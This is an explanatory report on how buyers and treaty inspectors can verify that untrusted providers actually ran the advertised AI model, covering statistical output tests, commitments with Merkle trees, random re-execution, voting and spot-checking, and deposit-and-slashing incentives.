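# Verifying AI inference run on untrusted hardware: spot-checks, reputation, dispute games and cryptographic proofs

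## What a buyer of AI inference cannot see

AI inference means running a trained model to get an output. Verifying it means establishing from outside that someone else's computer ran a particular model on a particular input and returned what the model produced. Many people and companies buy inference over the internet from a provider, whose machines run the model. The buyer sends text and gets text back, but nothing in the returned text records which model produced it, how heavily the provider had compressed the model, or whether the model received all of the buyer's input.

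*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of where cryptography and AI meet, calls the missing property computational integrity, the assurance that Output = Program(Input). This property doesn't guarantee that an answer is right, because a language model can be wrong even when the provider runs it faithfully.

Researchers have tried to provide this assurance in several ways. Some run statistical tests on the outputs, and others repeat a random part of the work on a second machine. Some networks record each provider's conduct or let challengers dispute a result, and cryptographic proofs can show that a computation was correct. Chip makers offer attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about the code it is running. The problem first concerned consumers, but it now matters for arms control too, because states that agreed to limit AI would want to know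 what each other's data centres were running.

### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the list has 128,000 entries and a token covers 3.94 characters of English on average, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model consists of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in layers that process the text one after another. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, and its 70-billion-parameter version has 80. At each position in a text, the model scores every token that could come next, and a sampling rule picks one, usually with some randomness.

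This report uses these two sizes, 70B and 8B for short, as a running example. A buyer sends a million requests a month to a provider that advertises the 70B model but could serve the 8B one. Each request has a prompt of 1,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Llama 3.3 Instruct 70B API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed eight sellers of that 70B model in late November 2026. One of them, Groq, charges 59 US cents per million input tokens and 79 cents per million output tokens for the 70B model, against 5 and 8 cents for the 8B model, according to its price list, *On-demand Pricing for Tokens-as-a-Service*. At those rates the buyer pays 1,380 dollars a month, and the same traffic on the 8B model would cost 130. The gap of 1,250 dollars gives a fair idea of how much a provider could save by serving the smaller model, though prices are not costs. The worry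 dates back to at least March 2024, when a partner at the investment firm Dragonfly asked in the essay *Don't Trust, Verify* how the user of a decentralized network could tell a 70B Llama from a 13B one.

*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes the two phases of serving a request. In prefill, the hardware processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. In decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, running the full model for each token because each depends on those before it. It keeps intermediate values for all earlier tokens in the KV cache, adding one entry per token and rereading the cache at every step.

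Prefill and decoding differ in cost because of how they use memory. A chip does arithmetic and fetches data at the same time, so the slower of the two determines its speed. Schreiber's *Inference Performance from First Principles* explains, using a 70B Llama, that during prefill the chip loads each weight once and uses it for every token of the prompt. Arithmetic is the limit in this phase. During decoding, the chip must load all the weights again at every step and does very little arithmetic with them, so fetching data is the limit. Providers reduce the difference by decoding many users' answers together as a batch, which lets them all share each load of the weights.

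*How fast can an LLM go?* calculates theoretical times for a 70B Llama on two Nvidia H100 chips, with one byte per weight. Prefilling 1,024 tokens takes 37 milliseconds. Each decoding step moves 85.5 gigabytes, of which 69.3 are weights, and takes 12.75 milliseconds, so an answer of 1,024 tokens takes about 13 seconds. Because 64 users share each decoding step, one answer uses only about 204 milliseconds of machine time, which is between five and six times the prefill figure.

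A checker who already has the answer doesn't need to decode. The checker can run the prompt and answer together through a single prefill pass, which gives the model's scores at every position, and then see whether the model would plausibly have picked each token the provider returned. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) builds a verification method on this approach and puts prefill throughput at three to five times that of decoding in practice. Based on the H100 example, checking a request with 1,024 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens takes about 75 milliseconds of machine time, compared with about 240 milliseconds to serve it.

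The checker needs the model's weights to use this shortcut. Anyone can download Llama's, but a buyer using a closed model cannot run the check because its weights are not public.

### What the provider can change

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can depart from what it advertised, and *VeriLLM* (2025) adds stopping early. One item on the list is quantization, which means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. A 70B model fills about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits. The weights are the same but more coarsely rounded. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) identifies serving at 4 bits instead of 16 as the cheat that matters for cost when the model stays the same. The savings below are estimated from the sizes and prices already given, not measured.

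| Change | What the provider does | Rough saving in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Serves the 8B model, an older release, or a distilled model (a small one trained to imitate a large one) | About nine tenths, going by price |
| Lower precision | Stores weights in 4 bits where the buyer expects 8 | Each decoding step moves about 51 gigabytes instead of 85.5 |
| Skipped layers | Leaves out some of the 80 layers | A tenth of the work for every eight layers |
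| Truncated context | Drops the earlier part of the prompt | Half the prefill if half the prompt goes, and a smaller cache to reread |
| Cached answer | Returns a stored answer to the same or a similar request | Nearly everything |
| Unchecked drafts | Lets a small model draft tokens and omits the large model's check of them | Most of the large model's decoding |
| Less reasoning, or an early stop | Cuts the budget of hidden reasoning tokens, or ends the answer too soon | In proportion to the tokens not generated |
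| Altered tokens | Changes words in an honestly computed answer | Nothing |

A provider doesn't have to do any of this all the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies providers that answer only a fraction of requests with a substitute model but bill every request at the advertised model's price. If the provider in the running example does this for one tenth of requests, it keeps an extra 125 dollars a month, and 900,000 of its million answers are genuine.

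Whether a change counts as cheating depends on what the provider promised. Two of the eight sellers on Artificial Analysis' list carry the label FP8, an 8-bit number format, and a buyer who reads the label has no grounds for complaint. Verification therefore needs a specification to check against. Karvonen and colleagues' specification includes the weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the random seed. Even a provider that follows the whole specification will not reproduce the checker's numbers exactly, because different hardware rounds differently, and a cheating provider can disguise some changes as rounding differences.

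The provider can also use the prefill pass, which takes little compute. It can write an answer with the 8B model, then run the 70B model once over the finished text to get genuine 70B internal values for anyone who requests them. Song calls this laundering. The answer will pass a check that examines only internal values and doesn't test whether the 70B model would have chosen those words.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

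"This output came from model M on input x" is a claim about one computation. The buyer in the running example cares about this claim, and most methods in this field address it.

The claim "Model M is what its maker says it is" concerns the model's history and properties, such as its training data, the computing power used to train it, and whether it passes a given safety test. A provider can run M correctly on every request even if M's maker has lied about all of these.

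No number of correct answers can show that a provider's machines did no other work. Song states that a *FlashProve-Next* proof shows that the provider holds a correct record of a computation, but not which chip performed it. A company could prove every answer it sold and still use its remaining chips for a secret training run.

Hidden data centres hardly matter to the ordinary buyer, but they may matter most for a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says treaty inspectors must establish that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, confirm that the declared models have the required properties, account for the use of all known data centres, and rule out hidden ones. No check on known machines can accomplish the last task, so it requires other means, such as intelligence work and whistleblowers.

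Evidence that a data centre did no forbidden work tends to come from accounting for its chip-hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an approach in which a data centre has as much of its activity verified as it can, then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. For example, a thousand chips running for thirty days supply 720,000 chip-hours. If the verified work accounts for 700,000 of them, the remaining question is whether 20,000 chip-hours are enough for a violation.

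### Who might cheat, and how much they fear detection

A seller has to cheat often to save much money, since each substituted answer saves only a fraction of a cent, and frequent cheating is easier to detect. Suppose the buyer rechecks one percent of a million requests, chosen at random. If the seller substitutes a tenth of its answers, about 1,000 of the 10,000 rechecked answers will be substitutes, and the buyer needs to recognize only a few of them.

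A saboteur wants to corrupt one answer, such as by putting a security hole in one customer's code or giving a false reading of one medical scan, and computes everything else honestly. The same one-percent recheck misses the bad answer 99 times in 100. Song's *FlashProve-Next* excludes small tampering with tokens from its guarantee, and any method that samples a small part of the work has a similar gap.

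The third opponent is a state hiding a programme. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) assumes the worst case, a government acting together with all its domestic companies. It owns the hardware and can secretly rehearse an evasion on a replica of the inspection system. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, where the software is exactly what the state declared. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) raises the possibility that a state might also slip undeclared work into a monitored server's batches. The state under inspection would not accept evidence that exposed its weights and code, because it has its own suspicion that the inspecting state may be after them.

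How much checking is enough depends on how much a cheater wants to avoid being caught. Cryptographers traditionally assumed either a semi-honest party, which follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, or a malicious one, which may do anything. Guarding only against semi-honest parties gives weak protection, but guarding against malicious ones takes a lot of computation. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) proposed a middle case with business, politics and diplomacy in mind: a covert adversary, which may break the protocol in any way but wants to avoid detection.

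Aumann and Lindell guarantee that the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least $\varepsilon$, called the deterrence factor, where $0 < \varepsilon \le 1$. In their protocol, one party prepares several encrypted copies of a computation, and the other opens all but one at random to inspect them. With two copies $\varepsilon$ is 1/2, and with ten it is 9/10. An attempt to cheat can still succeed. The guarantee applies per attempt because, as Aumann and Lindell explain, a party that cheats one time in a hundred and is otherwise honest has at most a one-percent chance of being caught in a given run, whatever the protocol.

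Cankaya's overview turns the idea into a rule for treaties. Cheating does not pay when

$$p \times C > G,$$

where $p$ is the probability of detection, $C$ the cost of detection to the cheat, and $G$ the expected gain. The rule fits a seller with customers to lose, and it fits a state that values the treaty. It fits the saboteur badly, since one wrong answer may be worth more than anything the saboteur stands to lose. And $C$ is less solid than it looks. A mismatch between two computations carries no label, as Cankaya points out, and may come from a stray bit flip or a fault in the checking software. A cheat who can plausibly blame a malfunction pays less when detected, and the deterrent shrinks accordingly.

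### Fixing the record before anyone checks it

For random checks to work, the provider must finalize all its records before the buyer chooses which request to recheck. Otherwise, the provider could use the 70B model only for the request it knows will be rechecked, or edit that request's record after the buyer has chosen it.

A provider can commit to a record without showing it by handing over the record's hash. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. The same data always give the same hash, changing one letter gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. The provider also adds a random value, called a salt, to the record before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone who guessed the contents of a short record could check the guess by hashing it and comparing the result.

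A Merkle tree extends this from one record to many. Take four requests. The provider writes a record $r_i$ of each, with the prompt, the answer and the settings, adds a salt $s_i$, and computes four hashes, the leaves of the tree:

$$h_1 = H(s_1, r_1), \quad h_2 = H(s_2, r_2), \quad h_3 = H(s_3, r_3), \quad h_4 = H(s_4, r_4).$$

It then hashes the leaves in pairs, and hashes the results together to get the root $R$:

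$$h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2), \quad h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4), \quad R = H(h_{12}, h_{34}).$$

The provider first sends the buyer only $R$. The buyer then picks a request at random, say the third. The provider reveals $r_3$, $s_3$ and two hashes, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$, but keeps the other three records private. The buyer uses these values to compute $h_3$, then $h_{34}$, then the root, and checks that the root matches $R$. To pass off a different third record, the provider would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

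The method scales well. A tree over the running example's million requests has 20 levels, so opening one record takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. A leaf can also cover much less than a whole request. Song's trees commit to the intermediate results inside a single inference, with a separate salt for each leaf. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The inspector would hold only the hashes, while the operator would store the data and open any records the inspector challenged, inside a facility that hides their contents from the inspector.

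A commitment keeps the provider from changing a record unnoticed, but it doesn't show that the record was true when it was written. If the provider answered the third request with the 8B model but recorded the 70B model, the hashes will still match, and the buyer will find out only by testing the answer itself.

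## What tests on the outputs alone can detect

Many buyers get only text from the provider, with no hashes, internal values or random seeds. A single answer is almost no evidence of which model wrote it, because a model that samples its words can answer the same prompt differently each time, and the 8B Llama often writes something the 70B could have written. Many answers together provide more evidence. A buyer with access to a trusted copy of the model can collect answers from both sources and use a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

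### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the two-sample test into an audit that a buyer can afford. Let $P$ be the distribution of the trusted copy's answers to a prompt and $Q$ the distribution of the provider's. The buyer assumes that $P = Q$ and gives up that assumption only if the samples would be very unlikely under it. To measure how far apart the samples are, Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It relies on a kernel, a function $k(y, y')$ that scores how alike two answers are:

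$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}\,[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}\,[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\; y' \sim Q}\,[k(y,y')].$$

The first term averages similarity over pairs of trusted answers, the second over pairs of provider answers, and the third over pairs with one answer from each source. If both sources have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the distance is zero.

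The kernel that Gao and colleagues prefer counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose the trusted copy returns "the red fox" and "the red dog", and the provider returns "a red fox" and "a big fox". The two trusted answers agree in two positions, and so do the two provider answers. The four cross pairs agree in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, which averages 1. The estimated distance is $2 + 2 - 2 \times 1 = 2$.

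To judge whether 2 is large, the buyer can pool the four answers, split them into two new pairs and calculate the distance again. There are only two other ways to pair them, and both give −1. The real grouping gives the largest distance of the three, but that would happen by chance a third of the time if $P = Q$. With hundreds of answers there are far more regroupings, and the buyer can reject $P = Q$ if fewer than, say, 5% of them give a distance at least as large as the real one.

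The kernel determines which differences the test can find. *AgentProv* (2026), which applies MMD to the tools that an AI agent selects, uses a kernel that scores 1 for two identical choices and 0 otherwise. With a short list of options and enough samples, this kernel reveals any difference in the distribution. It works badly on long answers because two answers are hardly ever identical. A kernel that counts the positions where two answers match works with fewer samples but misses some differences. If one model writes "red fox" and "blue dog" equally often, and another writes "red dog" and "blue fox" equally often, each word appears in each position at the same rate for both models, so the MMD is zero.

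In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that each asked for a continuation of a 100-character Wikipedia snippet, and drew about ten answers per prompt from each source. The test's median power (its chance of flagging a model that differed) was 77.4% against a range of quantized and watermarked versions. It had much less power to tell 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected nearly every swap between different models, but its power fell to 75% between Llama 3.1's 8B and 70B versions. A provider making the running example's substitution on every request would therefore go undetected in about one such audit in four.

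### What audits of commercial services found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model on sale from a particular provider. The endpoints came from nine companies and covered four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together.ai, one of only two providers that disclosed changes likely to affect outputs, passed every test even though it disclosed quantization. (Liang is a co-founder of that company, as the paper states.)

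*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer closed models such as GPT-5 in places where the makers don't sell them, without documenting where the requests go. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them between September and December 2025. They mainly used LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends selected questions and matches the answers against a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. They also used Gao and colleagues' test, which found a statistically significant difference from the official services in 40 of 66 comparisons.

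Zhang and colleagues also tried both methods on endpoints they had set up themselves. Fingerprinting missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases, while the two-sample test missed about 19% and wrongly flagged about 5%. Some of the fingerprint matches are still hard to believe. Two resellers' GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A model that small is unlikely to have produced all of those answers, so either the fingerprint was wrong or the resellers sent different requests to different models.

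*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten gateways, which sell many companies' models through one interface. The researchers trained a classifier for each model on features such as the correctness of its answers and the length of its reasoning steps. The GPT-5 classifier recognized 97% of the model's answers on OpenAI's own service. Across the nine gateways selling GPT-5, it recognized more than 90% of the answers from each of four gateways and less than 50% from each of three, with the lowest at 13%.

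Ordinary sellers of open models look better. *API-TAIL* (October 2026) examined 26 endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. For each endpoint, its test raised an alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. It had selected these endpoints as honest from their documentation and a short probe, so the result is mainly evidence of a low false-alarm rate. None of these audits sampled the whole market, and their failure rates cannot be combined into an estimate of how often providers cheat.

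### Cheating on a fraction of requests

A provider that substitutes a tenth of its answers dilutes the evidence tenfold. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* gives a formula for the number of test queries an auditor then needs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of requests that go to the substitute and $q$ the chance that a substituted answer is recognizable. The chance that $m$ queries turn up no recognizable substitute is about $e^{-\varepsilon q m}$, and to bring it down to $\delta$ the auditor needs

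$$m^* = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}.$$

For a small Qwen model run at 4 bits instead of 16, the paper reports $q = 0.42$ on a prompt that allowed widely varying answers. At 10% substitution, an auditor would need about 72 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one giveaway. On a prompt that allowed little variation, $q$ was 0.06, and the auditor would need about 500. These query counts are optimistic because the paper also reports a false-positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, 72 honest answers would include three or four apparent giveaways, so the auditor would need more queries to distinguish substitution from honest service.

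Honest providers also differ from one another. They choose different sampling temperatures (which control how random the choice of words is), penalize repetition or add their own instructions to the prompt, usually without documenting it. An auditor must tolerate all these variations to avoid false alarms, and *API-TAIL* found that doing so made two earlier tests ineffective. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and of a later rank-based test had no power to detect the substitution.

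*API-TAIL*'s own method uses the fact that a change of settings shifts all the answers, while partial substitution adds a few odd ones. The auditor runs the advertised model over each returned answer and measures the surprisal of each token, $s_t = -\log q_t(y_t)$, where $q_t(y_t)$ is the probability that the model gave to the token. The auditor then subtracts the surprisal $H_t$ that the model would produce on average at that position, adds up the differences and divides by their standard deviation:

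$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Next, the auditor finds the single temperature that brings the sum of the batch's $z$ scores closest to zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor runs the advertised model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and takes the highest of their 95th-percentile counts. An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 US cents in fees.

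The table gives the method's power when a seller of Qwen3.8-27B replaces 10% of 200 answers.

| Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sibling that uses only part of its weights for each token | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
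| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows are the same model from two sources, so detection can depend even on a substitute's serving settings. More requests usually increase the test's power. With 400, power against the outside provider's copy rises to 62% and 93%, but power against the developer's copy stays at zero on long answers.

Lower precision is harder still to detect. *API-TAIL* examined eight endpoints that used 4-bit weights and, on short answers, flagged each of them in at most 1.3% of audits. The rate is low partly by design, because the legitimate configurations include some with 4-bit weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) had already compared detection methods on quantized and partly substituted services. Zhang and colleagues cite it for the general point that output tests are weakest when the substitute's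 answers closely follow the advertised model's.

### Comparing providers on benchmarks

Buyers often care more about whether a model still performs its tasks well than about its distribution of words. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index in August that measures how much of an open model's accuracy each provider preserves. The company runs the official weights on its own machines, gives the same questions to every endpoint and reports each endpoint's score as a percentage of the score from its own machines. According to the company's *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the current version runs 500 tool-calling tasks three times each, 250 hard exam questions ten times each and 25 questions about long documents 25 times each, for a total of 4,625 runs per endpoint.

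Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference at launch. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints got 22% of the tool-calling tasks right, while the reference got 37%. On the exam questions, the GLM-5.2 endpoints with the tightest limits on answer length got half the reference's score or less.

Benchmarks can miss a substitution if the cheaper model does well on the chosen questions. One reseller sold what appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B as GPT-4o-mini. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored within two points of the real GPT-4o-mini on graduate-level science questions. On competition mathematics, it scored 3%, compared with 14% for the real model.

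A dishonest provider can also defeat a benchmark by recognizing it. Public benchmarks have fixed questions, so a provider can send those to the full model and all other requests to a cheaper one. Repeated prompts can also reveal a test, since few ordinary customers send the same prompt ten times, as Gao and colleagues' test does. Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* with such rerouting in mind. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the auditor requests one answer per prompt from the provider, typically draws 100 from a local copy of the model, and calculates where the provider's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, the ranks over many prompts are spread evenly from top to bottom.

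Another defence is to keep changing the questions. *KBF* (2026) generates new questions near the edge of what a model knows and keeps those that the official service answers consistently. It detected all 155 substitutions it tested across 16 commercial endpoints, with no false alarms in 16 controls. Buyers can also mix test prompts into their normal traffic so that the provider cannot identify them by account or timing.

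### Faults that look like fraud

Low scores often have innocent causes. Artificial Analysis attributes the gaps it measures to output limits, shortened reasoning and differences in how providers parse tool calls, and notes that providers sometimes ship bugs. The programmer Simon Willison says models are released with loose instructions for running them on a single platform, and others have to convert them. He considers tool calling especially fragile because models learn particular conventions for it in training.

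Makers of open models have a reason to check how other companies run them, because faulty deployments can hurt their reputation. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released a tool for this along with Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes releasing a model as half the work and getting it to run correctly elsewhere as the other half. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, one of the tool's checks sends requests with forbidden settings, such as the wrong temperature, and confirms that the provider rejects them. This catches careless providers, but a dishonest one can reject the bad settings and still run a different model.

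A buyer usually cannot tell from outside which kind of provider they have. All three resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% on Google's service. The researchers suspect that the resellers used the real model with its reasoning cut back to save money, but a misconfigured setting or a shortened prompt could have the same effect. Lin and colleagues planted facts early in a 25-turn conversation and asked for them at the end. On one gateway, GPT-4o usually failed to recall them. The gateway could have been dropping the start of the conversation, or it could have been using a smaller model, since GPT-4o-mini often failed to recall the facts even on OpenAI's own service.

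In either case, the buyer got less than they paid for and has good reason to switch providers. But an audit of this kind is weak grounds for a fine or an accusation of fraud.

### Why a passed test says nothing about one answer

All of these tests need a trusted reference. For a closed model, the only reference is the maker's own service, so a customer of that service has nothing independent to compare it with. The tests also need many queries, from a few hundred for *API-TAIL* to several thousand for a benchmark index. Their results remain valid only if the provider behaves the same way after the test as during it. Artificial Analysis dates its results for this reason, and Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a few probes every day or every few thousand requests.

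Even a perfect audit of the outputs would only describe the provider's answers as a group. *API-TAIL*'s test of short Qwen answers raises an alarm when at least eight of 200 answers look odd, because an honest provider can produce up to seven odd ones. After an alarm, the buyer still doesn't know which of the odd answers came from another model, and some substitutes may look normal. Without an alarm, a saboteur may still have changed a single important answer. To check a particular answer, the buyer needs more than its text, such as the random seed that would let a trusted machine replay the provider's choice of words.

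## Random re-execution: how many checks are enough, and when cheating stops paying

The most direct way to check a particular answer is to run the same request on another machine and compare the results, which is called re-execution or replay. The second machine needs only a prefill pass, so in the H100 example, rechecking every answer would add almost a third to the cost, and rechecking a random one in a hundred would add only 0.3%. The provider commits to its answers before the sample is drawn, and the checker needs a rule for deciding whether two runs match despite rounding differences.

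### How long a cheat survives

Suppose that a fraction $f$ of a provider's answers is false, that the buyer checks each answer with probability $q$, and that a check recognizes a false answer with probability $d$. The chance that any given answer is false, that the buyer checks it and that the check works is $q \times f \times d$. The provider gets past one answer with probability $1 - qfd$, and if the buyer draws each check independently, it gets past $n$ answers with probability

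$$(1 - qfd)^n.$$

With $q$ = 1%, $f$ = 10% and a perfect test ($d$ = 1), the provider has a 99.9% chance of not being caught on any given answer. After 5,000 answers, which the provider in the running example serves in under four hours, its chance of never having been caught is about 0.7%. More checks can make up for a weaker test, because the formula multiplies $q$ by $d$. A test that detects half of the false answers, used at a 2% check rate, is as effective as a perfect test at 1%.

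The provider's chance of going undetected after $k$ false answers is $(1 - qd)^k$, however many honest answers it gives in between, so cheating less often only delays detection. On average it delivers $1/(qd)$ false answers, including the one that exposes it. That is 100 at a 1% check rate with $d = 1$.

| False answers delivered | Chance of escaping at a 1% check rate | Chance of escaping at a 10% check rate |
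|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 500 | 0.7% | Practically none |

Sampling therefore catches repeated cheating but is likely to miss a single false answer. To catch a saboteur's one false answer with 95% probability, a buyer would have to check 95% of all answers. It is cheaper to check every answer that could do serious damage and sample the rest. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), which describes a commercial system for repeatable inference, suggests that users might eventually buy extra checks when they want more assurance.

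### Voting against spot-checking

Projects that ran on volunteers' home computers faced the same problem long before language models. Wong's *An Authentication Protocol in Web-computing* reports that SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, caught participants claiming credit for unfinished tasks to climb its list of top contributors.

In *Volunteer Computing*, Sarmenta (2001) compared two defences using a model in which a master computer hands out a batch of tasks to many workers. A fraction $b$ of the workers are saboteurs, and each returns a bad result with probability $s$. Sarmenta assumed two bad results for the same task always match, so saboteurs can vote together.

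With voting, the master gives each task to several workers and accepts the first result that $m$ of them return. If $\varphi$ is the chance that a single result is bad, the chance of accepting a bad one is

$$\sum_{j=m}^{2m-1} \binom{2m-1}{j} \varphi^j (1-\varphi)^{2m-1-j} \approx (c\varphi)^m,$$

where $c$ lies between about 1.7 and 4. Each further matching vote multiplies the error by roughly $c\varphi$. That is a large improvement if 1% of results are bad and a small one if 20% are. At 20%, even six matching votes leave more than 1% of the accepted results wrong.

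With spot-checking, the master does most tasks only once but mixes in some whose correct result it already knows, at a rate $q$. When a worker fails one, the master discards everything that worker has returned in the batch and bans it. A saboteur survives $n$ tasks with probability $(1-qs)^n$, which is the survival formula again with a perfect test. The share of bad results at the end of the batch is

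$$\frac{s\,b\,(1-qs)^n}{(1-b) + b\,(1-qs)^n}.$$

The denominator counts all the workers who survive, and the numerator counts the bad results from surviving saboteurs. A saboteur who always cheats soon loses everything, and one who hardly ever cheats does little harm. Sarmenta calculates that the most damaging plan is to aim for about $1/q$ bad results per batch, and that the error rate stays below

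$$\frac{b}{1-b} \cdot \frac{1}{qne}$$

whatever the saboteur does, where $e$ is about 2.718. The table applies his formulas to workers who each do 50 tasks.

| Method | Work per task | Error with 20% saboteurs | Error with 1% saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 1 | 20% | 1% |
| Voting, two matching results | 2.5 with 20% saboteurs, 2.02 with 1% | 10.4% | 0.03% |
| Spot-checking at 10%, with bans | About 1.1 | At most 1.8% | At most 0.07% |

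Voting gives a lower error rate than spot-checking when saboteurs are rare, but it requires at least twice the work. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* recommends spot-checking where an error rate of around 1% is acceptable, especially if more than about 5% of workers are saboteurs.

His simulations had 200 workers doing ten batches of 10,000 tasks, and he averaged each result over 100 runs. Spot-checking a tenth of the work reduced the error rate to about 4.5% even when 70% of the workers were saboteurs. With 20% saboteurs, voting alone would have slowed the computation more than 32-fold to reach an error rate of one in a million. Combining votes with spot-checks, and giving more weight to workers with good records, slowed it only about threefold for the same error rate.

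These results are too favourable for AI inference because they depend on discarding a saboteur's earlier results. Sarmenta's master can do this because it waits until the end of the batch to accept them. An inference buyer has usually acted on an answer by the time a check fails, so the 100 or so false answers delivered before detection have already caused harm.

Bans also have to last. If a saboteur can do $l$ tasks, leave and return under a new name, Sarmenta's error bound becomes roughly $b/(ql)$. With 20% saboteurs and 10% spot-checks, the bound is 4% if they stay for 50 tasks but 20% if they stay for ten, which is no better than not checking. New names were easy to get in 2001, when opening an email account took only minutes. Wong also objects that banned clients can return under new names, and proposes a chain in which each client shares one task with each of its two neighbours. The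 master accepts a client's results only if they match both neighbours' results on the shared tasks. If a fifth of the clients always lie in the same way, a false result passes only when three liars are next to each other in the chain. By Wong's formula, about 1.5% of the clients that pass are liars, but only 52% of clients pass.

### The deposit that deters

Requiring a deposit means that a new identity costs money. Many decentralized networks require each provider to post a stake, usually in cryptocurrency, and take some or all of it if a check shows that the provider cheated. This penalty is called slashing.

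Let $g$ be what the provider gains from one false answer, and suppose that it keeps this gain even if a check exposes it. A false answer costs the provider its stake $S$ with probability $qd$, so its expected profit is $g - qdS$. Cheating stops paying when

$$S \ge \frac{g}{qd}.$$

In the running example, each substituted answer saves about an eighth of a cent. At a 1% check rate with a perfect test, the deposit is 12.5 cents.

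A 12.5-cent deposit is enough only if the network stops the provider at the first failed check or takes another 12.5 cents for every failure. If the network instead settles once a month and can take the deposit only once, a provider that substituted all one million answers would gain 1,250 dollars and lose only 12.5 cents. The deposit has to cover everything the provider can gain before the network penalizes it.

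The assumption that a provider keeps its gain from cheating is realistic when the network pays as soon as an answer is delivered. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) models services that pay this way, because waiting for a possible recheck would add the delay that random checking is supposed to avoid. Providers pledge cryptocurrency that already serves as security elsewhere, and the penalty for cheating, called slashing, takes only a fraction of their current stake. If the fraction is one half, the initial stake must be twice as large as it would be if slashing took all of it, and the half that remains after one penalty may be too small to deter the next offence.

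Alves and colleagues assume that a provider loses its gain when a challenge succeeds, so cheating is unprofitable in their model when $(1-\pi)G - \pi S < 0$. Here $\pi$ is the probability of a successful challenge, $G$ is the most the provider can gain, and $S$ is its stake. At $\pi$ = 1%, the stake must exceed 99 times the gain, compared with 100 times if the provider kept the gain, so the assumption matters only when checks are frequent. Random audits in *EigenAI* carry no penalty of their own, so they deter a provider only if somebody follows up a failed audit with a formal challenge.

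A modest deposit will not deter a saboteur. If one corrupted answer is worth $10,000 to someone, a 1% check rate requires a deposit of $1 million. Wong doubts that financial losses would stop a determined saboteur at all, and describes how a saboteur could exploit a payment scheme that bans everyone in a group whose results disagree, by submitting false results to get honest participants banned.

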